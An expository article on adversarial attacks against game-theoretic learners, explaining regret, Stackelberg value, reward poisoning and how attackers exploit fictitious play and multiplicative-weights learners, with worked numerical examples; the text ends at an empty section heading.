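# Adversarial attacks on game-theoretic and competitive learners

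## Learning rules, attackers and how an attack is scored

An adversarial attack on a game-theoretic learner is an attempt to exploit or mislead an agent that improves its play through experience of a game with other agents. Programs that bid in auctions, set prices or choose routes through traffic can be such learners. The learner uses a fixed rule to update its strategy from the payoffs it has seen. The attacker manipulates the learner, either as another player or from outside the game. Many papers call an attacker who plays in the game the "optimizer". The subject combines game theory, whose first learning rules date from around 1950, with the much younger study of machine learning security, and most of its results are theorems.

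### A game, its equilibria and the value of commitment

A repeated game consists of T rounds of the same game. In each round, the players choose actions simultaneously and receive the payoffs listed in a table for that combination of actions. In the example below, the attacker chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the attacker's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
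| Top | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Top is better for the attacker whatever the learner does, and the learner's best response to Top is Left. Top and Left therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and each side gets a payoff of 1. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as choosing between Top and Bottom by coin toss. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but it may have none otherwise.

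The attacker can get more than 1 if it can publicly commit to a strategy before the learner moves. If it commits to Bottom, the learner answers with Right and the attacker gets 2. If it commits to choosing between Top and Bottom with a fair coin, Left and Right each give the learner 1/2 on average, and the attacker averages 2.5 if the learner breaks the tie by choosing Right. If the attacker played Top any more often, the learner would switch to Left, so 2.5 is the most it can get by committing. This is the attacker's Stackelberg value, the best payoff a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy when the other player best responds and breaks ties in the committer's favour. It is never below the committer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often above it.

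In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that committing to a strategy gives no advantage in such a game, so the Stackelberg value equals the Nash payoff. Games whose payoffs need not add up to zero, like the one in the table, are general-sum.

### How the learners learn

A learner does not need to know the payoff table. In some settings, it sees after each round the payoff that each of its actions would have produced. In others, called bandit feedback settings, it sees only the payoff of the action it took.

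In fictitious play, which Brown introduced around 1950, a player best responds each round to the opponent's average past play. After two rounds of Top and one of Bottom, the learner in the example assigns Top probability 2/3, so it expects a payoff of 2/3 from Left and 1/3 from Right, and plays Left. Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the players' average play approaches the set of Nash equilibria. Her result holds under any tie-breaking rule, as *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) explains.

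Fictitious play can approach equilibrium very slowly. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance to equilibrium shrinks like t^(−1/2) after t rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014 for the case where an adversary breaks the ties, and Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a 10-by-10 game with no ties after the first step where the rate is no better than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) gives games without ties in which the exponent is arbitrarily close to zero. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may not converge at all. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a 1996 result by Monderer and Sela that this can happen even when each player has only two actions, under some ways of breaking ties. For an attacker, it probably matters more that the rule is deterministic except at ties, so anyone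 who has watched the game can compute the next move.

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, hides the next move behind a lottery. The rule gives each action a a weight

W(a) = exp(ε × the total that a would have paid so far),

where ε > 0 is the learning rate, and plays a with probability W(a) divided by the sum of all the weights. Take ε = ln 2, about 0.69, so that each point of payoff doubles a weight, and let the attacker play Top, Top, Bottom.

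| Round | Chance of Left | Chance of Right | Attacker plays | New weights (Left, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Top | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Top | 4, 1 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | Bottom | 4, 2 |

The learner enters the fourth round with a 2/3 chance of playing Left. The history determines this probability exactly, but not which action the learner will draw.

In the follow-the-regularized-leader family of learning rules, the learner each round picks the mixed strategy that maximises its total payoff against past play, minus a penalty on strategies that concentrate on few actions. The penalty keeps the learner from switching abruptly between actions whose total payoffs are close. Multiplicative weights is the member of this family whose penalty is negative entropy, a standard measure of concentration.

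These rules share a feature that matters to an attacker: they choose actions based on cumulative payoffs. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a definition from earlier work by Braverman and colleagues on auctions. Over T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's cumulative payoff is more than γT behind another's. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, the learner plays an action that is more than ten points behind with probability at most 1%. A learner is mean-based if it satisfies this condition for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so is EXP3, a related algorithm commonly used for bandit feedback.

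### Regret and swap regret

Regret is the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff the learner actually got. In the three rounds above, the learner's expected payoff was 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/5, or about 1.37. Playing Left throughout would have given a payoff of 2, so the regret is about 0.63. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T whatever the others do. Such growth is called sublinear, written o(T), and it means that the average regret per round goes to zero. Multiplicative weights is no-regret when ε suits the length of the game. Fictitious play is not, because a learner has to randomise to have low regret against every opponent, as Xu and Zhao (2020) point out in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*.

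A learner can have low regret and still make a large, systematic mistake. Suppose it chooses among three actions over 100 rounds. In the first 50 rounds it plays A and scores 1 each time, while B and C would have scored 0. In the last 50 it plays B and scores 0 each time, while C would have scored 1 and A would have scored -1. The learner's total is 50. The best single action, C, would also have totaled 50, so the regret is zero. Yet the learner would have doubled its total by playing C whenever it played B.

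Swap regret detects this by measuring how much a learner would have gained if, every time it played a given action, it had played the best substitute for that action instead. Here the swap regret is 50. In 2005, Blum and Mansour gave a general method for turning a no-regret rule into one with sublinear swap regret. Deng and colleagues show that low regret implies low swap regret when there are only two actions, so the conversion is unnecessary in that case.

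When every player has low regret, the empirical distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions under which no player would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action instead. When every player has low swap regret, play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. If a mediator drew a joint action from such an equilibrium and privately told each player its part, no player would gain by disobeying, even after hearing it. In zero-sum games, low regret for both players is enough for their average strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium.

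These guarantees concern only frequencies over the whole history. Xu and Zhao note that the players' current strategies may cycle under follow-the-regularized-leader, or move away from a fully mixed equilibrium under multiplicative weights. A coarse correlated equilibrium may even consist entirely of actions that are inferior whatever the other players do. Most importantly, the guarantees require every player to have low regret, and an attacker need not use a learning rule that ensures this. The learner's own regret stays low against such an attacker, but the joint outcome may not be an equilibrium.

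### What changes when the victim has company

An attack on a lone learner distorts what it sees so that it settles on the wrong action, and the effect ends there. In a game, the other players' payoffs depend on that action, so they adjust, which changes what the victim faces next. The size of the effect therefore depends on players that the attacker did not tamper with. In the example game, the adjustments would stop at once, because Top is better against either column and the row player has no reason to change action.

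In 2023, the idea that an attack on one agent could cascade through a multi-agent system was still largely a conjecture. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning, stated it as a belief and called for measurements. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has since proved a version of it for strongly monotone games, a class of continuous games with a single Nash equilibrium that many learning rules converge to. In these games, corrupting one agent's payoff readings can move the point at which the whole group settles.

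Having several learners can also reduce how much an attacker must change. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a two-player example in which the attacker wants both players to choose action 1. For each player, action 1 gives a reward of 3 or 1 depending on the other's choice, and action 2 gives 2 or 0. Action 1 is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so players who account for each other's choices will choose it without any attack. An attack method designed for single learners ignores the other player's choice and compares rewards of 3 and 1 with rewards of 2 and 0. Because these ranges overlap, it alters data that already favoured action 1.

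### Four ways to reach a learner

An attacker can act just by playing the game against the learner. It needs legal moves and some idea of how the learner will respond to them, but no access to the learner's data or software. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) treats this as a planning problem in which the optimizer (the attacker) chooses its whole sequence of moves, taking into account how each will change the learner's later play.

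A player may instead lie about its preferences. This works on learners that estimate the game, including their opponent's payoffs, and then compute a strategy from the estimate. In the example, an attacker that pretends to prefer Bottom will lead such a learner to play Right. The attacker then gets 2 if it has to keep up the pretence by playing Bottom and 3 if it can stop pretending, compared with 1 if it is honest.

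In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the payoffs a learner observes or the payoffs recorded in its data. This type of attack gives the attacker the most control over what the learner believes. The attacker is usually not a player in the game. It may intervene round by round during learning, or edit a fixed dataset before the learner sees it.

An attacker can use the remaining route only where agents share what they learn, for instance by exchanging messages or pooling updates to a common model. Standen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who intercepts and changes a genuine message from one who sends false messages, and they expect the first to be harder to defend against because the message comes from a trusted source. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), they tested how much it helps to choose the victim, the message and the moment carefully. In simulations with reinforcement learners,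 these refinements made attacks more effective in 15 of 30 scenarios.

The boundaries between these kinds of attack are not always sharp. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) study a victim that learns by making small random changes to its action and checking whether its costs rise or fall. The attacker receives a leaked, possibly noisy signal about each change and adds a matching change to its own action. The victim then mistakes the effect of the attacker's change for the effect of its own, and the two settle at a different point than they otherwise would. This is an attack by playing because the attacker does not alter the victim's measurements, but it depends on a leak that an ordinary player would not have.

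### Two ways of keeping score

An attacker who plays the game is usually scored by comparing its payoff over T rounds with a benchmark, normally T times the Stackelberg value, because the Nash payoff would be too easy to match. Deng and colleagues prove that the attacker can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mixture of the others). In the example, an attacker who plays Bottom with probability 0.51 in every round makes Right worth 0.51 to the learner and Left 0.49. A no-regret learner discovers this commitment through play, without any announcement, and drifts to Right, so the attacker averages about 2.49.

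An attacker's gain points to a weakness in the particular learning rule only if it exceeds the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to T. In zero-sum games, an attacker cannot achieve such a gain against a no-regret learner, and research there measures smaller, sublinear winnings over the value of the game. In both cases, the score measures the attacker's profit rather than the victim's loss, and the two can differ considerably in a general-sum game.

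An outsider who changes rewards may have no payoff in the game. Papers on this kind of attack usually fix a target and count the attack as successful if the learners follow the target in all but o(T) rounds and the attack budget, the total size of the changes over all rounds or records, is also o(T). *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this standard. Yao and colleagues relax the first condition, requiring only that the attack move the learned equilibrium by some constant distance, wherever it ends up. For recorded data there are no rounds to count, and the aim is to find the smallest edit that works. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023), an edit works if the target is the only equilibrium of every game that the learners would still find plausible.

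An attacker can have a lasting effect while changing rewards by a vanishing average amount per round. Suppose the row player in the example always plays Top, and an attacker wants the column player, who learns from bandit feedback, to choose Right. Whenever the learner plays Left, the attacker changes the observed reward from 1 to −1. Right gives an unaltered reward of 0 and soon looks better. From then on the learner rarely tries Left, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward. This attack requires rewards below zero. If altered rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker could only make Left tie with Right. More generally, the 2023 paper on online attacks proves that reward poisoning alone can fail when altered rewards must stay within the original bounds.

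A sublinear budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but it can still be large over a fixed number of rounds. Over a million rounds, a budget that grows like the square root of T comes to 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per round on average. One that grows like T^(5/6) is also sublinear, but it comes to 100,000 units, or a tenth of a unit per round. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a victim might well notice changes of that size. The constants that the notation leaves out can make the budget larger still.

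### Why the results are scattered

The best-known survey of the area, by Standen and colleagues and later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, covers little of this work. They searched ten conferences on machine learning, agents and security, added papers that cited three well-known papers, and narrowed the resulting 350 to 85 and then to 57. To be included, a paper had to involve deep learning, with either reinforcement learning or cooperating agents, and an attack at execution time, after the agents had finished training. It also had to contain experiments and be at least five pages long. The only system they found that did not use reinforcement learning was a group of networks that recognise objects together.

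The criteria suit the survey's purpose, but they exclude most of the game-theoretic literature, and the excluded papers often fail more than one of them. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* has no neural network and no experiment, and its victim is still learning during the attack. It builds on an auction paper by Braverman and colleagues that appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, which was not among the ten venues surveyed.

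Differences in terminology also divide the field. Work on outsiders who pay or mislead players into changing their behaviour is called "steering", "policy teaching" or "game redesign" as well as "poisoning", and some of it assumes a benevolent designer. Subsidies that guide learners to a good equilibrium and bribes that guide them to a bad one involve similar mathematics, so results on subsidies are often directly relevant to bribes, although a search for attacks would miss those results.

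## Predicting and exploiting a learner in zero-sum games

In matching pennies, the attacker and the learner each choose Heads or Tails. The attacker wins a point from the learner if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin, so the value of the game, the most the attacker can guarantee itself per round, is 0. Anything the attacker wins beyond that comes from how the learner learns.

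### Fictitious play can lose every round

Suppose the learner uses fictitious play and chooses Heads when its two actions are tied. It wins when its action differs from the attacker's, so it plays Tails if the attacker has played Heads more often than Tails, and Heads otherwise. An attacker who knows this can work out the learner's next move and copy it.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
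|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's past Heads–Tails | 0–0 | 1–0 | 1–1 | 2–1 | 2–2 | 3–2 | 3–3 | 4–3 | 4–4 | 5–4 |
| Learner plays | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Attacker plays | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Learner's total | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 | −9 | −10 |

After ten rounds, the attacker has played Heads and Tails five times each, so the learner would have scored 0 by playing either one every round. It scored −10, so its regret is 10 and grows by one point per round. Each player has used Heads and Tails equally often, as they would in equilibrium, so checking the frequencies alone would not reveal a problem.

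Breaking ties with a coin toss only halves the learner's loss. In odd rounds, the learner's actions are tied and the attacker averages 0. But each odd round breaks the tie and makes the learner's next move predictable, so the attacker wins every even round and gains an average of T/2 points over T rounds.

### Estimating how the opponent learns

The attack above requires exact knowledge of the learner's rule. Chang and Kaelbling, in *Playing is believing* (2001), designed an attacker that is given only the type of rule and estimates the rest from the learner's moves. The learner it attacks uses policy hill climbing (PHC), which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and, each round, moves a small amount of probability, δ, towards the action with the highest estimate. This works well against an opponent with a fixed strategy, but a PHC learner cannot detect that its opponent is reacting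 to it.

The attacking algorithm, PHC-Exploiter, estimates the learner's current mixed strategy by counting its actions over a recent window of rounds. It compares this estimate with the one from the previous window to estimate how fast the learner's strategy is changing. It then checks whether it is winning, meaning that its expected payoff is higher than its equilibrium strategy would get against the learner's current play. If so, it puts all its probability on its best action. If not, it shifts its own strategy gradually, at the learner's estimated speed.

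In matching pennies this produces a cycle. Suppose the learner is playing only Heads. The attacker also plays only Heads and wins every round, while the learner gradually moves to Tails. Once the learner passes 50% Tails, the attacker starts to lose and moves slowly from Heads towards an even mix. It is still playing mostly Heads, so the learner continues all the way to Tails. The attacker then switches to Tails at once, and the pattern repeats with the sides reversed.

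Chang and Kaelbling calculate that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the learner's strategy and learning speed averages 1/6 of a point per round. It gains 1/2 point per round in the winning phases and loses 1/6 in the losing phases, and the two last equally long. In a simulation with a window of 5,000 rounds, PHC-Exploiter played against WoLF-PHC, a PHC variant that changes its learning speed depending on whether it is winning. PHC-Exploiter averaged 0.08 points per round, about half the calculated figure, because it had to estimate its opponent's strategy and learning speed.

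This is the only experiment that Chang and Kaelbling report in detail. They also tried other games, including rock-paper-scissors, and say that PHC-Exploiter got at least its equilibrium payoff against multiplicative weights and every existing rule they considered a fair opponent, which is a much weaker result than getting more than that payoff. In games with a single equilibrium in pure actions, PHC-Exploiter behaves like ordinary PHC, and both players generally settle at the equilibrium.

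### Why a no-regret learner cannot lose much

The attacker wins 0.08 per round, so its winnings grow in proportion to T. A no-regret learner cannot lose at such a rate in a zero-sum game, or in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs in every cell add up to the same number. Deng and colleagues give a short proof. Let V be the value of the game to the attacker.

1. Over T rounds the attacker uses its actions with certain frequencies. Treat these as a mixed strategy. By the minimax theorem, no mixed strategy guarantees the attacker more than V, so the learner has some action b that holds this one to an average of V or less.
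2. If the learner had played b in every round, the attacker's total would have been at most VT.
3. The learner's actual total is lower than b's total by at most its regret. Whatever the learner misses goes to the attacker, so the attacker's total is at most VT plus the regret.

The proof holds no matter what the attacker knows. Even an attacker with the learner's code can gain only an amount sublinear in T. But the proof's last step requires the players' interests to be strictly opposed. When they aren't, an attacker can sometimes gain an amount proportional to T.

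The attacker can always get VT by playing a max-min strategy, one that earns at least V on average whatever the learner does. Its surplus, the amount above VT, is therefore somewhere between zero and the learner's regret. How much of this an attacker can collect depends on the learning rate, which the papers on the subject call the step size and write η. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, by Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, gives bounds for multiplicative weights that together limit the surplus to

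ln(m)/η + ηT/2,

where m is the number of the learner's actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For matching pennies with T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the limit is 69 + 50 = 119 points. Fictitious play with a known tie-breaking rule loses 10,000.

### Passive surplus

The first term arises because the learner is slow to drop bad actions. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) call it passive surplus because the attacker collects it by repeating one strategy. In one of their example games, the attacker chooses a row and receives from the learner the payoff shown.

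| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of the rows | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The value is 0, and playing the three rows with equal probability is a max-min strategy. Against it, C and D each cost the learner 2/3 of a point, while A and B cost nothing. A learner using multiplicative weights does not know this at first and plays C or D half the time. After t rounds the probability has fallen to

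1 / (1 + exp(2ηt/3)).

With η = 0.01, this falls to 27% after 150 rounds and under 1% after 750. Multiplying by 2/3 and summing over all rounds shows that the attacker gains about 69 points, nearly all of them early in the game.

The total surplus depends mainly on how many actions the learner has to abandon. It hardly depends on how bad C and D are, because if the learner's losses from them doubled, it would abandon them twice as fast. Assos and colleagues show that, in a long game, a max-min strategy earns a surplus of about ln(m/k)/η, where m is the number of learner actions and k is the number that are best responses to the strategy. Here m is 4 and k is 2. An attacker with several max-min strategies should use the one with the fewest best responses. In matching pennies, both of the learner's actions are best responses to a fair coin, so there is no passive surplus.

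Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to follow-the-regularized-leader rules with a broad class of penalties. They prove upper and lower bounds on the surplus that are proportional to the number of bad actions divided by η. This suggests that the surplus grows in proportion to the number of bad actions, but the constants in the bounds also depend on m and k. For multiplicative weights, the surplus grows only logarithmically. At η = 0.01, a learner with 99 bad actions and one good one gives up about 460 points, less than seven times as much as a learner with one bad action and one good one.

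The number of points a learner gives up also depends on its penalty. Multiplicative weights never reduces an action's probability to zero, whereas a learner with a Euclidean penalty (half the sum of the squared probabilities) stops playing bad actions after a finite time. In the game above, a Euclidean learner with η = 0.005 stops playing C and D after 150 rounds and gives up about 25 points, compared with 69 for multiplicative weights with η = 0.01. The comparison is fair because, at these step sizes, both learners shift between two evenly matched actions at the same speed.

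### Active surplus

In matching pennies the attacker has to vary its play to gain anything. Suppose it alternates between Tails and Heads, starting with Tails, against a learner that uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01. In the first round the learner is equally likely to play either side, so the attacker gains 0 on average. Having seen Tails, the learner plays Heads with probability 0.505 in the second round. The attacker now plays Heads and gains 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01 on average. The learner's weights on the two sides are then equal again and the pattern repeats, so 10,000 rounds yield about 50 points.

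Alternating earns exactly T/2 times tanh(η), which is close to ηT/2 when η is small. Assos and colleagues prove that no attacker can earn more than ηT/2 in this game, so alternating is practically optimal. Fictitious play with ties broken by coin toss is the extreme case of a very large η, where the learner's slight preference for Heads becomes a certainty and alternating earns T/2.

This active surplus exists because the learner updates only between rounds. Assos and colleagues also study a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, in which the learner adjusts constantly. There the attacker's payoff at each instant equals the rate at which the quantity

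(1/η) × ln(the sum over the learner's actions of exp(η × cumulative payoff))

is falling. The attacker's total is therefore the difference between the starting and final values, which depends only on how often it used each action and not on the order. One fixed strategy is as good as any sequence. They give an efficient method for finding it, though Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that the published running time leaves out a factor that grows with the length of the game.

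With separate rounds, order matters, and the trick from matching pennies works in many other games. Take a max-min strategy x and split it into two strategies, x′ and x″, whose average is x. The attacker plays x′ and then x″. Since x″ equals 2x − x′, its payoff in the second round is twice what x would earn there, minus what x′ would earn. And x earns at least V. The two rounds together therefore bring in at least

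2V + (payoff of x′ before the learner's update − payoff of x′ after it).

The learner's update moves it towards actions that do better against x′, so the bracketed term is positive as long as the learner can move between actions with different payoffs against x′. The term is proportional to η. The attacker needs a max-min strategy to which the learner has two best responses, and those responses must have different payoffs against at least one action that the strategy plays with positive probability.

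Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this condition usually holds in large games with random payoffs. When each player has ten actions and payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, their theorem guarantees an active surplus with probability of about 99%. But the guaranteed amount is tiny, because the constant multiplying ηT includes the number of cells in the payoff table raised to the power of −6. For multiplicative weights with T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the guaranteed surplus is less than a hundred-billionth of a point.

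Actual gains can be far larger. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who cycles through Rock, Scissors and Paper gains about η every three rounds, or 33 points at the same settings. Simulations in *No Coin Left Behind* also show active surplus in this game growing at the predicted rate. The theorem is best read as a result about growth rates, not as an estimate of an attacker's winnings.

### The learner's choice of step size

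A smaller step size reduces the active surplus and increases the passive one. The amounts below are for a game of 10,000 rounds against multiplicative weights.

| Step size η | Passive surplus in the 3-by-4 game | Active surplus in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 692 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 498 |

In some games, an attacker can gain in both ways. In the 3-by-4 game, an attacker who alternates Row 1 and Row 2 gets about 119 points at η = 0.01, because the learner is slow to abandon C and D and lags behind the switching between A and B.

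Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conclude that the learner best limits the total surplus with a step size η of order 1/√T, the usual choice for keeping regret low. Both kinds of surplus then grow like √T. For T = 10,000, η is around 0.01, and the active surplus in matching pennies is 0.005 points per round. In a game of 100 rounds with η = 0.1, it is 0.05 points per round.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines learners that act on noisy scores, so an attacker cannot predict their probabilities exactly, and that use a step size that shrinks over time. Under some conditions on how responsive and stable the learner is, alternating play still earns a surplus proportional to the sum of the step sizes. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the surplus grows like √T, as it does without noise. Under these conditions, zero-mean noise with finite variance may reduce the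 surplus but does not remove it.

### Pure actions suffice

Many of these strategies have the attacker play a mixture in every round, and the theorems count the average payoff of that mixture. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that in zero-sum games the attacker can do about as well with a fixed schedule of single actions. (The same paper shows that planning is computationally hard in general-sum games.)

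To get the passive surplus, the attacker only has to play each action about as often as the max-min strategy prescribes, in any order. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, rounding loses at most one point for each action in the mix. The active surplus requires a more even schedule, in which the number of times each action has been played stays within one of its target throughout the game. The simplest such schedule alternates Heads and Tails. The proof also requires a small step size and the same condition on best responses as before.

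They also analyse an attacker who plays the best single action against the learner's current mixed strategy, as the attacker did against fictitious play. This attacker earns at least V in every round, and its total falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. The second guarantee is weak because the total surplus over V per round can never exceed the regret, so an attacker who earned exactly V every round would also satisfy it.

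These surpluses are averages over the learner's random choices, and single games can differ widely from them. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies at one point each, the attacker's total has a standard deviation of about 100 points, twice the active surplus at η = 0.01, so the attacker would finish ahead in only about 69% of such games. A longer game does not improve the attacker's chances if the learner adjusts its step size to the length, because the surplus and the standard deviation both grow like √T.

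## Steering a learner when interests are not opposed

In a zero-sum game, the attacker can exceed the value of the game by no more than the learner's regret, which a no-regret learner keeps small. This limit doesn't hold in general-sum games, because a move by the learner can greatly increase the attacker's payoff without reducing the learner's own. Deng and colleagues show that in some of these games, an attacker can get far more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner.

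### Reaching the Stackelberg value

An attacker can get close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by adjusting its strategy until the response it wants from the learner is strictly the learner's best. In the first section's example, it did this by playing Bottom 51% of the time. The general method has four steps.

1. Let α be the strategy that achieves the Stackelberg value V, and let b be the learner's response to it. Find another strategy α′ against which b beats each of the learner's other actions by at least some amount κ > 0.
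2. In every round, play α with probability 1 − δ and α′ with probability δ, for some small δ. Against this mixture b is better than any other action by at least δκ.
3. Each round in which the learner plays something else therefore adds at least δκ to its regret relative to b. If its regret is at most R, it can make at most R/(δκ) such mistakes. Since R is sublinear, so is the number of mistakes.
4. In all other rounds the attacker averages V − ε, where ε is δ times the difference between V and what α′ earns against b. Its total is at least (V − ε)T − o(T), and it can make ε as small as it likes by choosing a small δ.

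Step 1 relies on the assumption about dominated strategies. If no α′ existed, then by the minimax theorem, some mixture of the learner's other actions would do at least as well as b whatever the attacker plays. Then b would be weakly dominated, which the assumption rules out.

Otherwise, the attacker may be unable to get its Stackelberg value, as a small change to the example game shows. Suppose the learner gets 1 instead of 0 when the attacker plays Bottom and the learner plays Left. Left now always pays the learner 1, while Right pays 0 against Top and 1 against Bottom. The Stackelberg value is 2, which the attacker gets if it commits to Bottom and the learner breaks the tie by choosing Right. But no attacker strategy makes Right strictly better than Left, so a learner that always plays Left has zero regret, and the attacker can get at most 1 per round from it.

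The theorem describes the long run, but the choice of δ matters a great deal in shorter games. In the original example with 10,000 rounds and a learner that uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01, suppose the attacker plays Bottom 51% of the time, spread evenly over the game. Right is then better than Left by only 0.02 per round. The learner shifts to Right so slowly that it plays Left in about 2,800 rounds, and the attacker averages 1.92 instead of the long-run 2.49. Playing Bottom 58% of the time lowers the long-run average to 2.42, but the learner shifts to Right much sooner and the attacker averages 2.33.

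### A game in which the attacker gets much more

Against a no-regret learner with only two actions, an attacker can earn at most the Stackelberg value plus a sublinear amount. Deng and colleagues therefore use a game with three learner actions to show that this bound can fail. The attacker's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0.01) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
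| Bottom | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the attacker commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid and the attacker gets −2. If the attacker commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0. It gets exactly 0 against Left and −2 against Mid, and against Right its losses from Top at least cancel its gains from Bottom.

The attacker would like to play Bottom against Right, for a payoff of 2, but the learner prefers to answer Bottom with Mid. A mean-based learner judges Mid by its average payoff over all past rounds, so the attacker can lower that average in advance by playing Top. During this phase, the learner's payoff of 0.01 for Left draws it to that action, where the attacker loses nothing, and away from Right, where the attacker would lose 2 per round.

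Suppose the attacker plays Top for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner uses fictitious play, always choosing the action with the highest cumulative payoff and breaking ties in the order Left, Mid, Right.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next action | Attacker's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
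| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 2,500 | 25 | −2,500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 5,051 | −1 | −4,949 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 | Right | 4,898 |
| 9,999 | −4,949 | −1 | 0 | Right | 9,896 |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | | 9,898 |

When the attacker switches to Bottom, Left is 50 points ahead of Right and loses one point per round. The two are level after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right one round later. Mid is now the best response to Bottom and gains a point per round, but it started 5,000 points behind and catches up only as the game ends. The attacker collects 2 points in each of the last 4,949 rounds, an average of 0.99 per round over the whole game.

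The learner scores 50 points in the first half, loses 51 in the next 51 rounds and scores 0 after that, for a total of −1. Always playing Mid would have scored 0, as would always playing Right, while always playing Left would have scored −4,950. The learner's regret is therefore 1 point over 10,000 rounds.

So the learner has met the no-regret standard almost perfectly. Yet its swap regret is 4,950, nearly all of it because it played Right in rounds where Mid would have paid 1. (A learner with sublinear swap regret would hold the attacker to the Stackelberg value.)

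### The same attack on a no-regret learner

The same schedule also works, though less well, against multiplicative weights, which is a no-regret rule, unlike fictitious play. With η = 0.01, the bait builds up so slowly that the learner still plays Right 38% of the time at the end of the first half. The attacker loses about 4,400 points in the first half and wins about 9,500 in the second, a net gain of about 5,100. The learner's expected regret is about 41 points.

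| Learner | Rounds | Attacker's average per round | Learner's regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.0004 |

Even the weakest of these results gives a far larger surplus than is available in zero-sum games. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, multiplicative weights gave up about 50 points, which luck could easily hide. Here it gives up 5,100 points, with a standard deviation of only about 80.

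Deng and colleagues prove the result for every mean-based learner, and the attacker does not need to know which one it is facing. Their proof sets the bait to √γ, where γ is the parameter in the definition of a mean-based learner and a smaller γ means a more precise learner. A bait of 0.01 corresponds to γ = 0.0001. In a 10,000-round game, a learner that precise would play an action more than one point behind with probability at most 0.01%. Multiplicative weights with η = 0.01 is much less precise and chooses almost evenly between two actions one point apart, which is why the attack needs so many more rounds to approach its limit.

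With a bait of 0.01, the attacker's average payoff approaches 0.99 per round. It falls 0.01 short of 1 because the attacker has to wait for Left to lose the lead that the bait gave it. In Deng and colleagues' construction, the bait shrinks with γ, and the attacker's total is T − o(T).

### The attack as a path

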